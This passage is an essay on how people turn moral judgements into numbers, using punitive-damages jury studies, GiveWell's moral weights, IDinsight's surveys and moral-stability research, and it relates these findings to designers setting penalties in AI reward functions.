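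Feigenson (2003) makes a more useful criticism in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of the book that collects this research. He accepts the results but thinks the book slants them against juries. For instance, he doubts that a correlation of .42 is "quite weak", because correlations of that size are ordinary for complicated outcomes. Scores on the US law school admission test predict first-year grades about equally well. The comparison seems generous, though, because a test and a year's grades measure different things, whereas these juries were judging the same cases on the same scale. Sunstein and colleagues raise a more serious limitation themselves, which is that the participants read brief summaries instead of sitting through a trial, and the simulated juries did not deliberate. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes how deliberation can move a verdict far from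 the median.

### Scaling without a modulus

The researchers' explanation comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. Experimenters who ask people to rate loudness with numbers usually set a modulus first, for example by telling everyone that a certain noise counts as 5. In what psychologists call scaling without a modulus, people choose their own starting points, so one listener may call a tone 200 while another calls it 10. If the first listener gives the next tone 500, the second will probably give it about 25. They agree that the new tone is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers still differ by a factor of 20.

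In symbols, person j's number for wrong i is

x_ij = m_j × v_i

where v_i is how bad the wrong is, in a unit that everyone shares, and m_j is the private unit of the person answering. If this were the whole story, people would differ only in level, as designers A and B do.

Suppose five jurors all think that one case deserves 4 units of punishment and a milder case deserves 2, but they value a unit at $10,000, $50,000, $200,000, $1 million and $5 million. For the graver case they would award $40,000, $200,000, $800,000, $4 million and $20 million. The median is $800,000, but the mean is about $5 million because one juror's unit is so large. Differences in units like these produce the long right tail, even when jurors agree about the case. If the juror with the smallest unit hears the graver case and the juror with the largest hears the milder one, the graver case gets $40,000 and the milder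 one gets $10 million, which reverses the order they agree on.

Laboratory work on loudness and brightness had already shown most of this pattern. As Kahneman and colleagues summarise it, people agree fairly well on ratios, the answers to any one item have a long right tail, and the spread of the answers grows roughly in proportion to their average. Stevens also used an unlimited scale for moral questions, asking people to judge the severity of crimes and of legal punishments. As the theory predicts, people who gave higher dollar awards on average also spread their awards more widely, with a correlation of .90 between a person's mean and standard deviation.

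A better test is to remove each person's private units and see whether agreement increases. Taking logarithms of each person's dollar awards raised the share of variance due to the cases from 6% to 42%. Replacing the awards with ranks, which removes the units entirely, raised it to 51%. Ranking the ratings in the same way gave 58% for punishment and 42% for outrage, so ranked dollar awards are about as informative as ranked ratings.

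Sunstein and colleagues also fitted a curve that converts an average punishment rating into the median dollar award of everyone who judged the case, with separate curves for medium and large companies. They then compared two ways of estimating that median from 12 people, either asking them for dollar amounts or asking them for ratings and applying the curve. The ratings gave the more accurate estimate in 25 of the 28 versions, and in the typical version the error from asking for dollars was 2.18 times as large. But the target was only the median of the participants' own awards, so the procedure can make a small panel match a larger one even if the larger one is badly wrong.

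It is harder to say whether the private units mean anything. Someone who awards ten times as much as other people in every case might really believe that companies deserve ten times the punishment. If so, we would expect the size of people's awards to correlate with something else about them. Kahneman and colleagues report no significant correlation with demographic characteristics, or with the weight people said they gave to malice or to the harm done. Arbitrary numbers mentioned in a question also change dollar answers a great deal, which suggests that people's units are not firmly fixed. Kahneman and colleagues concede that nobody yet had the data to separate the arbitrary part from the meaningful part, and a failure to find correlations is not strong evidence when the measurements are this noisy. The obvious check for designers is to ask for indifference probabilities, which do not depend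 on anyone's unit.

### From outrage to a number

The private unit is one of several things that affect how a moral reaction becomes a sum of money. The researchers propose an "outrage model" in which the judgement develops in stages. The company's behaviour produces outrage. Outrage and the harm done together produce an intention to punish, which combines with facts about the defendant to produce a dollar amount.

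The cases came in different versions to test this. Making the injury more severe did not change how outrageous people found the behaviour, but it slightly raised the punishment ratings and increased the average award from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. Making the company larger changed neither outrage nor punishment ratings, but it nearly doubled the average award, from about $526,000 to $1.01 million, presumably because a sum that hurts a medium-sized firm may be trivial to a much larger one.

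Two people can be equally outraged and equally keen to punish, and still have good reason to name different sums. Something similar could easily happen with reward functions. A penalty of 50 is severe for an agent that earns 10 per task and negligible for one that earns 10,000. If one designer has the first agent in mind and another has the second, their penalties for the same lie could differ a thousandfold without any error or disagreement about lying. Researchers who ask designers for penalties should therefore tell them what the agent earns, or they will mistake differences in scale for moral disagreement.

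If the model is right, designers may also disagree about what a penalty is for. Outrage did not depend on the outcome in this experiment, but designers usually assign moral rewards to outcomes. A designer who penalizes recklessness may give a near miss the same penalty as an injury, while one who penalizes harm will not. These designers differ in their values, or at least in their moral theory, and no choice of unit will remove that difference.

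### How much of the order people share

The claim that people agree on the order of wrongs rests largely on averages. Sunstein and colleagues compared the average punishment ratings of men and women, of black, white and Hispanic participants, and of people of different ages and incomes. The median correlation between groups was .99. Women were 0.37 points more severe than men on the punishment scale, but they ordered the cases in nearly the same way.

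Feigenson points out that this apparent near-perfect consensus may not be that surprising. Averaging removes the quirks of individuals, and demography explains little about how people vote on juries, so splitting a sample by sex or income is not very different from splitting it at random. The Spearman-Brown formula supports his point about averaging. If one person's punishment rating has a reliability of 0.40, the average of 50 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.97. The result does show that rich and poor, or old and young, do not differ much as groups on these cases. It shows much less about whether any two people agree, and the researchers note that individuals within each group still vary considerably.

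The correlation between two individuals' punishment rankings was between .50 and .60. If the underlying judgements follow a bell curve, two jurors picked at random would agree about which of two cases deserves more punishment roughly 67% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Despite this agreement, a single designer could easily rank outcomes in an unusual order. Each person judged each case only once, so the data cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement is a lasting pattern difference and how much is occasion error.

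The cases also all involved a company whose product or service had injured a customer. Sunstein and colleagues say they don't know whether the consensus would hold for sexual harassment or racial discrimination. People agreed less when the list was more mixed. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum evaluated public issues from a list of 37, many of them environmental. Some rated each issue's importance, for example, and others said how much they would pay towards a solution. Even after each person's answers were converted to ranks, differences between the issues accounted for only 23% to 28% of the variance, about half the figure for the injury cases. Taking logarithms of the sums people would pay raised the share from 4% to just 8%. Private units explain some of the scatter, but people evidently also cared about different things.

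Comparing wrongs of different kinds can even reverse their order. In another experiment from the same paper, 114 people set punitive damages for a child's serious injury caused by a faulty safety cap, a business fraud, or both. People who saw one case gave a median of $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who saw both, 75% gave more for the injury, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. Compensation was $500,000 for the injury and $10 million for the fraud, which may explain some of the gap among people who saw only one case. But a reward function also puts lies, property damage and injuries on one scale, so the strong agreement about product-injury cases is probably close to the best designers can hope for. Designers do have the advantage of seeing all the wrongs at once.

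### Dollars or logarithms

Juries look less erratic in research on real verdicts. In *The Predictability of Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues (1997) found a strong correlation between compensatory and punitive damages in a year of jury trials from 45 of the most populous US counties, and again in 25 years of awards from California and from Cook County, Illinois. In their analysis, the logarithms of the awards roughly follow a bell curve, and the objective facts of a case predict them rather well.

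Sunstein and colleagues agree with all of this and see no conflict with their own data, which also look much more orderly on a logarithmic scale. They answer that the people in court "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". A defendant who knows the logarithm of an award fairly accurately may still face either a modest loss or a disastrous one.

Figures from the Supreme Court's decision in the Exxon case, quoted by the law blog Litigation and Trial (2008), show how both sides can be right. Across state civil trials, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages had a median of 0.62, a mean of 2.90 and a standard deviation of 13.81. The Court took this as a sign of "stark unpredictability". But if the ratios had that median and mean and their logarithms followed a bell curve, the standard deviation of the ratios would be about 13.3, close to the real figure. On the logarithmic scale,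 the awards don't look erratic, and about two-thirds of the ratios would lie within a factor of six of the median. In dollars, a company that owes $1 million in compensation would typically pay another $620,000 in punitive damages, but the average would be $2.9 million, and the chance of paying more than $10 million would be about 6%.

Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010), in *Variability in Punitive Damages*, reply that the Court misread the ratio. They call its high and variable values an artefact of not accounting properly for the compensatory award, which is the main factor explaining the punitive one. By contrast, *Punitive Damages*, a study of 63 awards of $100 million or more, found them highly unpredictable and not significantly correlated with compensation. This objection is weakened by the study's selection of only very large awards, which narrows their range and so lowers the correlation,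 much as it would lower an ICC.

The logarithmic analysis is also incomplete because it leaves out verdicts of zero. Feigenson discusses this objection and thinks a company could estimate its chance of facing any award and multiply that by the predicted size of an award. That may be right, but zeros were common for the mildest cases in the mock-jury experiment, where the median verdict was sometimes $0. Designers would face a similar choice with minor wrongs such as a white lie, and disagreement over whether to penalise one at all may matter more than disagreement over how much.

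Like the defendant, an agent faces the raw penalty, not its logarithm. If one designer's penalty for a wrong is ten times another's, the first designer's agent will give up ten times as much to avoid it, however small the difference looks on a logarithmic plot. An analysis in logarithms can usefully show that the designers share a moral outlook, but their agents may still behave differently.

Designers have one big advantage over jurors, which is that one designer normally sets the whole table of penalties. In the simulation, a different set of people judged each case, so differences in their private units distorted the comparison between cases. When one designer sets every penalty, a unit that multiplies them all cancels out of the exchange rates among the wrongs. For those rates, the 51% from the ranked awards is probably a better guide to agreement than the 6% from raw dollars, although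 ranks don't measure how far apart people place the wrongs.

Designer B's doubled penalties showed that the choice of unit matters when the task reward is fixed. A task reward of 10 could serve as a modulus, or shared reference value, if designers ask how many finished tasks would make up for a lie. A designer who sees the 10 as just a setting in the code will still pick a private unit, and the resulting penalties will set the rate at which the agent trades lies for finished tasks.

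## What happens when experts set moral trade-offs for real decisions

The mock jurors set awards for invented cases, but GiveWell needs such numbers for real decisions. It is a non-profit that recommends charities according to how much good they do per dollar. Some of the programmes it compares prevent children from dying of malaria, while others give cash to very poor households, so it has to decide how much it values preventing a death compared with raising incomes. It calls its values for good outcomes "moral weights", and for several years it invited all its staff to submit their own (GiveWell, *Research on Moral Weights*, 2019).

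This is probably the closest comparison to several designers scoring the same moral outcomes. The staff knew the subject well, and their numbers influenced where donations went. They valued benefits instead of setting penalties, but the ratios work the same way.

### Eight colleagues, four outcomes

One round of these values survives in an undated spreadsheet called *Personal Values Sheet*, probably from around the middle of 2017. In it, one person's low and high values for a year with obstetric fistula, a serious childbirth injury, are 0.254 and 0.659. IDinsight (2017), a research organisation that works with GiveWell, used the same figures in an analysis that August.

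Eight staff valued four outcomes: doubling one person's consumption for a year, averting a year with fistula, averting the death of a child under 5, and averting the death of someone aged 5 or older. The sheet let them choose any anchor for their values, so the raw numbers mean little by themselves. One person gave 8 for averting a child's death and 0.27 for doubling consumption, while another gave 80 and 1. They therefore valued averting a child's death about 30 and 80 times as much as doubling consumption. Across all eight staff, the values for averting a child's death differ by up to a factor of 10, and these ratios by up to a factor of 3.4.

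| Exchange rate | Lowest of eight | Median | Highest of eight | Highest ÷ lowest | Ninth column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-5 death, in doublings of consumption | 30 | 56 | 100 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Death at 5 or older, in doublings | 72 | 109 | 261 | 3.6 | 25 |
| Death at 5 or older, in under-5 deaths | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Under-5 death, in years with fistula | 16 | 42 | 100 | 6.3 | 2 |
| Year with fistula, in doublings | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

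The ninth column has a staff member's name at the top, but all its values match those in a column headed "Anyone". In *Notes on how to engage with our cost-effectiveness analysis* (2019), GiveWell tells outside readers of a later model to enter their own values in the "Anyone" columns, so the ninth set may be defaults that nobody chose. If they are the staff member's real views, the range for a child's death grows from 3.4-fold to 14-fold.

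Without it, the disagreement is moderate. Two of the eight people picked at random typically differ by a factor of about 1.65 in their rates for a child's death. The person with the lowest rate would treat a certain loss of one doubling of consumption as equal to a 3.4% chance of a child's death, while the person with the highest rate would treat it as equal to a 1% chance.

All eight valued averting the older person's death above averting the child's, and both far above the other two outcomes. But they split over fistula and consumption. Five put a year with fistula higher, two put it lower and one valued them equally. Their rates between these two outcomes varied threefold, no more than their other rates did, but the outcomes are so close in value that a threefold difference is enough to reverse their order. Similarly, we should expect nearly all designers to rank a killing as worse than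 a lie, but they could easily split over whether a lie is worse than a broken window, even if their numbers vary equally in both cases.

The staff's exchange rates between outcomes differ by a factor of three or more, even after removing differences in the overall level of their numbers. Those differences in level make up about four-fifths of the squared disagreement on the logarithmic scale, which is what arbitrary anchors would produce. The usual agreement statistics are still high. Kendall's W is 0.91, and the ICC on logarithms is 0.98 for consistency and 0.93 for absolute agreement, mainly because the list has two mild outcomes and two grave ones with a wide gap between them.

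### Why the staff differed, and why they may have agreed too much

GiveWell says its staff set their weights in several ways. Some built explicit models of what makes a death bad, with terms for life expectancy, the gradual development of personhood, the grief of relatives and economic contributions at different ages. Staff also read research on how people trade money against risk, looked at what governments and the World Health Organization do, and consulted philosophers. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* lists intuition as another source.

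These methods can easily give different answers. Someone who thinks personhood develops slowly, or who counts lost earnings, will give more weight to an adult's death, while someone who counts remaining years of life will give more weight to a child's. So part of the gap between 1.2 and 4 in the table probably reflects real disagreement about what makes death bad.

Individuals were also unsure of their own numbers. Each of the eight gave a pessimistic value, an optimistic value and a best guess for a year with fistula. The typical person's optimistic value was about four times the pessimistic one, a wider spread than that among the eight exchange rates between fistula and consumption. Some of this uncertainty must be about facts, such as how much surgery improves a woman's life.

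The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease, gives every condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The weight is a kind of exchange rate, because it is the fraction of a healthy year a person loses by living with the condition for a year. GiveWell's *Surgery to Repair Obstetric Fistula* (2017) gives the 2013 weight for fistula as 0.342, close to those for moderate dementia (0.377) and the untreated loss of both arms (0.383).

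The spreadsheet cites GiveWell's fistula page as its source, and three of the eight staff have 0.338 among their fistula values. A fourth person's best guess, 0.507, is exactly 1.5 times 0.338. Several people seem to have started with the same published figure and either kept or adjusted it.

Agreement of this kind is only as reliable as the published figure. GiveWell (2020) notes that the disability weight for blindness was 0.6 in 2008 and has since changed. In *Grant for Iron Repletion RCT* (2025), GiveWell warns that the weights for anaemia rest on little evidence. Designers who use the same table of harms could likewise agree closely without making their own judgments.

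The staff had also chosen to work for the same organisation and could probably see each other's columns. People who refuse on principle to put a number on a life are unlikely to apply for the job. I expect strangers would disagree more than these eight did.

### Six researchers value the same work

The spreadsheet has only one set of values per person, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is occasion error, the variation in one person's answers from one occasion to another. Two experiments by Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute are more useful for this, though his participants assigned values to research and grants instead of moral outcomes.

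For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) recruited six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They compared 15 pieces of research, from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. For each pair an app showed them, they estimated how many times as valuable one item was as the other.

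The six ranked the items fairly similarly, but one person valued their top item about 10^5 times as much as their bottom item, while for another the ratio was over 10^12. In the terms used for penalties, their values differ greatly in stretch.

Individuals also contradicted themselves. One participant's answers along a chain of comparisons (2 × 100 × 2) implied that one item was 400 times as valuable as another, but the same participant said 33 times when asked directly. Another took particular care to be consistent, but still gave answers that put the ratio between two items at either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used.

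Sempere's researchers differed by orders of magnitude, while GiveWell's staff differed by a factor of three. The researchers spent only an hour or two on the task, but I think the main reason for the gap is that the value of research depends on hard factual questions. One participant commented that he had very little intuition about a paper's impact unless he had thought deeply about which later decisions it had changed. GiveWell tries to settle the factual questions separately, and "doubling one person's consumption for a year" is a fairly precise outcome. Designers who score something as vague as "harmful advice" may therefore have disagreements closer in size to those of Sempere's researchers than to those of GiveWell's staff.

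In the second experiment, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers estimated the value of nine grants, giving 90% confidence intervals. Most did this both with the app and by comparing each grant with a reference grant. In 19 of 45 cases, a researcher's two intervals for the same grant did not overlap. A designer's estimates of a penalty could be just as inconsistent, and nobody would notice if the designer estimated it only once.

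Sempere reports that the researchers' final estimates mostly agreed after an hour's discussion. All six intervals for one grant overlapped, but this was easy to achieve because one of them ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere notes that people may converge because they have shared what they know or because of social pressure, and he treats the convergence as only weak evidence of accuracy.

### From many numbers to one

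GiveWell had to turn its staff's weights into a single recommendation, so it calculated each charity's cost-effectiveness with each person's weights and took the median of the results. This can give a different answer from taking the median of each weight. For example, with the median weights from the table, a programme that averts one death under age 5 and one at 5 or older is worth 56 + 109 = 165 doublings of consumption. Adding up each person's own two weights and taking the median of the eight totals gives 149. The answers differ because taking the median of each weight separately can combine one colleague's view of children with another's view of adults.

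As with the jury awards, a median limits the effect of extreme answers. If a ninth colleague gave a rate of 10,000 for a child's death, the mean would jump from 57 to about 1,160, but the median would rise only from 56 to 62. The median would also be 62 if that colleague refused to trade a life for any amount of income, which amounts to an infinite rate.

The median copes less well with staff turnover. GiveWell found that its weights could swing widely from year to year as people joined and left, which made them hard for charities to predict. The spreadsheet suggests that replacing all eight staff members with similar people would commonly shift the median by about 30%, if the eight are typical of the people GiveWell hires.

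GiveWell had other reasons to move away from staff weights. Some staff put much more effort into the exercise than others, but everyone's answers counted equally. Staff also had limited insight into the lives of the people they were trying to help, and no special ability to make moral judgements on their behalf.

### Asking people in Kenya and Ghana

GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight to survey people more like the recipients. Between May and September 2019, interviewers used two methods to question about 1,820 people living in poverty in Kenya and Ghana.

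The first method, which economists call the value of a statistical life, starts from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. Interviewers described a disease that kills 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and asked how much respondents would pay, in instalments over the ten years, for a vaccine or medicine that lowers this to 15 in 1,000. The average for a child under 5 was about $204. Two hundred such reductions avert one expected death, so the value of a life comes to about $40,800. IDinsight divided this by $286, roughly a year's consumption for one poor recipient of cash transfers, and got 143 doublings of consumption. GiveWell had not yet checked this conversion when it published the results.

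The second method was a choice experiment in which respondents chose between programmes for the community. For example, one programme might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten. Interviewers kept raising the number of cash transfers to see when the respondent would switch. This put the value of a child's life at about $91,000, or 318 doublings, more than twice the first figure.

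*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, describes the two sets of results as similar. That is defensible, since the choice experiment was too imprecise to show a real difference. But the twofold gap between the two methods, within one survey, still matters to anyone who has to choose a number. It is a large fraction of the 3.4-fold gap between the GiveWell staff members who differed most.

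### People who would not trade

The choice experiment was imprecise mainly because many people never changed their answer as the amounts rose. About 38% of respondents always chose the programme that saved more children, even against $10 million in cash transfers, and 8% always chose the cash. The other 54% switched. At IDinsight's conversion rate, $10 million is about 35,000 doublings of consumption, so the people who always chose to save more children either had an exceptionally high exchange rate or didn't accept any rate. One Kenyan respondent said that life "cannot be valued using cash".

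The average depends heavily on how analysts treat respondents who always chose lives. The estimate was about $201,000 per life in Ghana, where 52% did so, and about $14,500 in Kenya, where 24% did. Both standard errors were several times larger than the estimates. A median would have been more stable. About half of those who switched did so at $30,000 or less, so the median respondent's value was finite and above $30,000 (about 105 doublings).

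It is hard to know whether these refusals are sincere. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Preferences* (2018) reports on a pilot in Kenya. When both programmes saved lives and gave out cash in different proportions, the researchers thought people who never switched held a rational view. But they doubted that the refusals were true preferences when the choice was simply between cash and a life. GiveWell suggests that some people may see life as too sacred to price, while others may not want to seem callous in front of an interviewer.

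IDinsight later tried to reduce this kind of bias. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* records a $299,083 grant for the work, which included pilots in Kenya and India. The team asked respondents to explain the questions back to the interviewer, gave them time to think, warned them that people often answer hypothetical questions unrealistically, and tried rewarding honest answers. None of this made preferences more consistent than in 2019, according to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. Roughly a quarter of respondents still refused to give up a child's life for any number of cash transfers, compared with 24% in Kenya six years earlier. This similarity suggests that refusal is not just random error.

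But many people in these pilots also refused to trade reductions in childhood anaemia for cash, and nearly all refused to trade away a young woman's access to family planning. Few people can believe anaemia is infinitely worse than poverty, so I suspect the question's format causes some of the refusals. If a designer sincerely refuses, no finite penalty can represent their view, which is the difficulty Shakerinava and colleagues identified.

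### Thirty times the benefit for twice the price

The willingness-to-pay method has a different weakness, which researchers call insensitivity to scope. If a life has a fixed value, people should pay about twice as much for a vaccine that removes twice the risk, as long as the cost is small compared with their income. But in the main survey, respondents would not pay proportionally more to cut the risk by 10 in 1,000 than by 5 in 1,000.

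The pilot had shown the effect even more clearly. One vaccine lowered the risk of death from 50 to 49 in 1,000, and another lowered it from 50 to 20 in 1,000, which is 30 times the benefit. GiveWell reports that people would pay only about twice as much for the second vaccine. The value of a life is calculated by dividing the payment by the reduction in risk, so the second vaccine gives a value about one-fifteenth as high. IDinsight used a reduction of 5 in 1,000 in its main survey to match earlier studies, and GiveWell accepts that a much larger reduction would probably have produced a much lower value.

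Small probabilities confused many respondents. Only 34% knew at the first attempt that a 1-in-100 risk of death is larger than a 2-in-1,000 risk. In the pilot, 37% got this right, compared with 70% of a group of Americans who answered online. But confusion can't fully explain why the 2019 answers failed the test of proportionality, because they failed it even among the respondents who understood probabilities best. Studies in rich countries often find the same failure.

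Poverty may explain part of this result. The respondents lived on about $300 a year each, so they could pay 30 times as much only for the cheapest vaccine. Designers have no such limit when they choose penalties. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using indifference probabilities to check a penalty, since people also have to think about small chances of death when they give those probabilities. A designer should answer for several probabilities and check whether the implied exchange rate stays the same.

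### How the weights changed

Before the 2019 survey, GiveWell estimated a 35% chance that it would lead at least four staff members to change a moral weight by 25% or more, according to its *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*. GiveWell later raised its official weight for a child's death from 48 to 100, citing both the survey and independent arguments for giving health more weight relative to income.

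| Value in doublings of consumption | Under-5 death | Death at 5 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the eight staff, about 2017 | 56 | 109 |
| GiveWell's estimate for other institutions, 2017 | 93 | 75 |
| GiveWell, early 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice experiment | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, November 2019 | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, 2025 (deaths from malaria) | 116 | 73 |

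The most striking change is that the ranking reversed. All eight staff had valued averting an older person's death more highly than a young child's, but the survey respondents did the opposite, as did the donors GiveWell surveyed in 2020. GiveWell noted on its blog in 2017 that most other institutions already valued averting a child's death at one to two times as much as an adult's. So informed colleagues can agree unanimously on which outcome is worse and still disagree with most others.

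The November 2019 weights were deliberately round numbers that treated all deaths alike. In 2020 GiveWell varied the weights by age, blending donors' answers, one staff member's weights and years of life lost. GiveWell (2025) weights a death at 84 for a newborn, 134 for a child aged five to nine, 86 for a 40-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. A year of healthy life lost to disability counts as 2.3. GiveWell remains dissatisfied with these weights, and according to its *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, some of its staff value the outcomes "much differently".

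Other organisations have reached similar figures, but not always independently. SoGive's *Guided moral weights clarification tools* gives £5,000 for saving a life and £50 for doubling someone's consumption for a year. SoGive reached this same ratio of 100 to 1 through a structured group process called Delphi. *Moral Weights according to EA Orgs* quotes the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as saying it would defer to GiveWell for consistency.

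These differences have sometimes mattered little. In 2019 GiveWell tried other plausible weights and found no major change in its near-term plans for dividing money between charities. The differences matter more when two programmes are close. In one example, GiveWell rates a life-saving programme at 10 times the value of cash transfers and an income programme at 6 times. If it doubled the value it places on consumption, both would score 12. The life-saving programme's score would rise too because healthier children earn more as adults. The most extreme of the eight staff differed by more than a factor of two, so they could have disagreed about which programme to fund.

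## How the method of asking changes the numbers

Occasion error limits how closely designers can agree, because two people who hold identical views but give unsteady numbers will still give different numbers. The usual formula for the limit is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are retest reliabilities, meaning how closely each person's numbers correlate with the same person's numbers on another occasion. In the mock-jury experiment, two people's punishment rankings correlated at between .50 and .60. Nobody asked those jurors twice. But if each juror's ranking would have correlated at .75 with the same juror's ranking a week later, the true correlation between jurors would be between .67 and .80. Some of the apparent disagreement between people may just be people disagreeing with themselves.

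### Asking the same person again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. People rated whether the character should do it, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), and rated them again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names in between so that fewer people would recognise the stories. The two ratings of a dilemma correlated at .66 on average. In the average dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating, typically by nearly two points, and 14% crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or back.

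Most of the instability looks like occasion error rather than people changing their minds for good reasons. Reasoned changes ought to last, but when 241 of the participants came back for a third session, those who had already changed a rating were more likely to change again. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about 17% of the changes between the first two sessions.

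These dilemmas are deliberately hard, which might exaggerate how much people's answers change. However, earlier retests of moral questionnaires gave correlations from .44 to .82, and Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found dilemma judgements about as stable as answers to two such questionnaires.

People's answers also vary when they choose between two options, though choosing is simpler than giving a rating. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants saw the same six pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the layout shuffled. When nearly everybody favoured the same patient, people repeated their own choice at least 99%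 of the time. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed 52 people, participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs. These percentages understate how much people vary, because they compare each answer with that person's majority answer. The averages and spreads in the study imply that two answers from one person to the same controversial pair would differ roughly 17% to 20% of the time.

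Most of the reversals happened when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how much priority that person gave each patient, and people changed their answers more often when the two priorities were similar. People also took longer when they went against their usual choice, so haste does not obviously explain the reversals.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions and found that people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time. They also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−.12). Some people gradually relied more on the feature they considered most important. They could have been tired, or they could have been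 working out what they thought, and Keswani and colleagues point out that one can't tell which from the choices alone. So if designers revise their penalties in a second session, it would be a mistake to assume that the revision is just noise and average it away.

In the larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, asking a different person changed the answers only somewhat more than asking the same person on a different day. Models fitted to two sessions of the same person made the same choice for 83% of all possible pairs of patients, on average, compared with 78% for models of two different people. Some of this disagreement is fitting error, because 60 choices are not enough to fit a model exactly. Even models fitted to an artificial chooser who was perfectly consistent agreed only 89% of the time. The models of different people had less fitting error because they drew on all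 of each person's sessions, so the comparison slightly understates how consistent each person was.

### Ratings and free numbers

The number also depends on the procedure used to get it. In direct rating, the respondent places each outcome on a category scale, and the position is the number. Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997) compared direct rating with other procedures in *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods*. They asked 104 students, most of them studying medicine, to value 13 states of health. The rating scale was a drawing of a thermometer that ran from 0 (worst imaginable health) to 100 (best imaginable health).

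Rating was the most reliable method tested. Differences between the health states accounted for 77% of the variance in the students' ratings, and students rated a plainly worse state above a better one only about 2% of the time. The layout may explain part of this advantage, because students could see many of the states on one thermometer but valued them one at a time with most other methods. The known weakness of rating scales is that people tend to spread their answers along the scale and avoid its ends, whatever they are rating. This pushes the ratings of mild and grave outcomes closer together than they should be.

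In magnitude estimation, respondents can give any numbers, as long as an outcome that is twice as bad gets a number twice as large. Researchers usually average the logarithms so that a few huge answers don't dominate the average. Without a modulus, a reference outcome whose number is fixed in advance, each respondent picks their own unit, as the mock jurors did with dollars. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman report on 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who each judged one injury case. Differences between the cases explained 34% of the variance in individual punishment ratings, 1% in dollar awards and 31% in the logarithms of those awards.

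A modulus gives everyone the same starting point. The US Department of Justice used one in a 1977 survey described by the Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank. The survey set the theft of a bicycle parked on the street at 10 and had 60,000 people each score 25 crimes from a list of 204. In the published scores, trespassing in somebody's backyard scored 0.6 and beating somebody badly enough to need a doctor scored 6.2, so people rated the beating about ten times as bad. The department's Bureau of Justice Statistics thought such scores could help show whether sentences were appropriate.

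A modulus makes every number depend on one item. If that item is bicycle theft, someone who thinks it trivial has to give larger numbers to everything else, and will look harsh about murder, assault and fraud only because of their view of bicycle theft. A modulus also doesn't correct for stretch, and some people find it hard to work with. Schkade and colleagues quote a participant in the old loudness experiments who preferred having no fixed standard because "I could just relax and contemplate the tones".

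### Gambles and trade-offs

The standard gamble measures an indifference probability directly. In the version Krabbe and colleagues used, a student imagined living permanently in some state of health and could exchange it for a gamble between the best and the worst imaginable health. The probability was raised and lowered until the student couldn't choose. If the student would accept at most a 4% chance of the worst health to escape the state, the state is 4% as bad as the worst health. The time trade-off uses time instead of risk. The student says how many years in the best health are as good as ten years in the state. If the answer is nine, the state has a value of 0.9 and is 10% as bad.

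In a person trade-off, respondents compare groups of people, for example by saying how many prevented injuries would do as much good as preventing one death. The answer is already an exchange rate. The method's main problem is that some respondents refuse to make the comparison, as IDinsight found when it asked people to choose between saving lives and handing out cash. Refusals also make reliability figures hard to interpret, because someone who always says "no number is enough" is perfectly consistent but hasn't given an exchange rate.

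The table compares the methods on two of the health states. The mild state involves only some problems with usual activities. The grave state involves severe pain, severe problems with walking, self-care and usual activities, and some anxiety. The columns for each state show how many points out of 100 the students' average value fell below the best imaginable health. The willingness-to-pay answers are the share of a monthly student budget that people would pay to get their health back.

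| Method | Mild state | Grave state | Grave ÷ mild | Variance due to health states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 26.6 | 89.3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| Willingness to pay | 13.2 | 54.4 | 4.1 | 49% |
| Time trade-off | 7.4 | 72.2 | 9.8 | 65% |
| Standard gamble | 4.4 | 65.6 | 15 | 58% |

The students judged the grave state to be about 3 times as bad as the mild one when they used a thermometer, and 15 times as bad when they used a gamble. This roughly fivefold gap is larger than the 3.4-fold gap between the GiveWell staff members who differed most over a child's death. Yet the average ratings and the average gamble values correlate at .96 across the 13 states, so a researcher who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the method hardly mattered.

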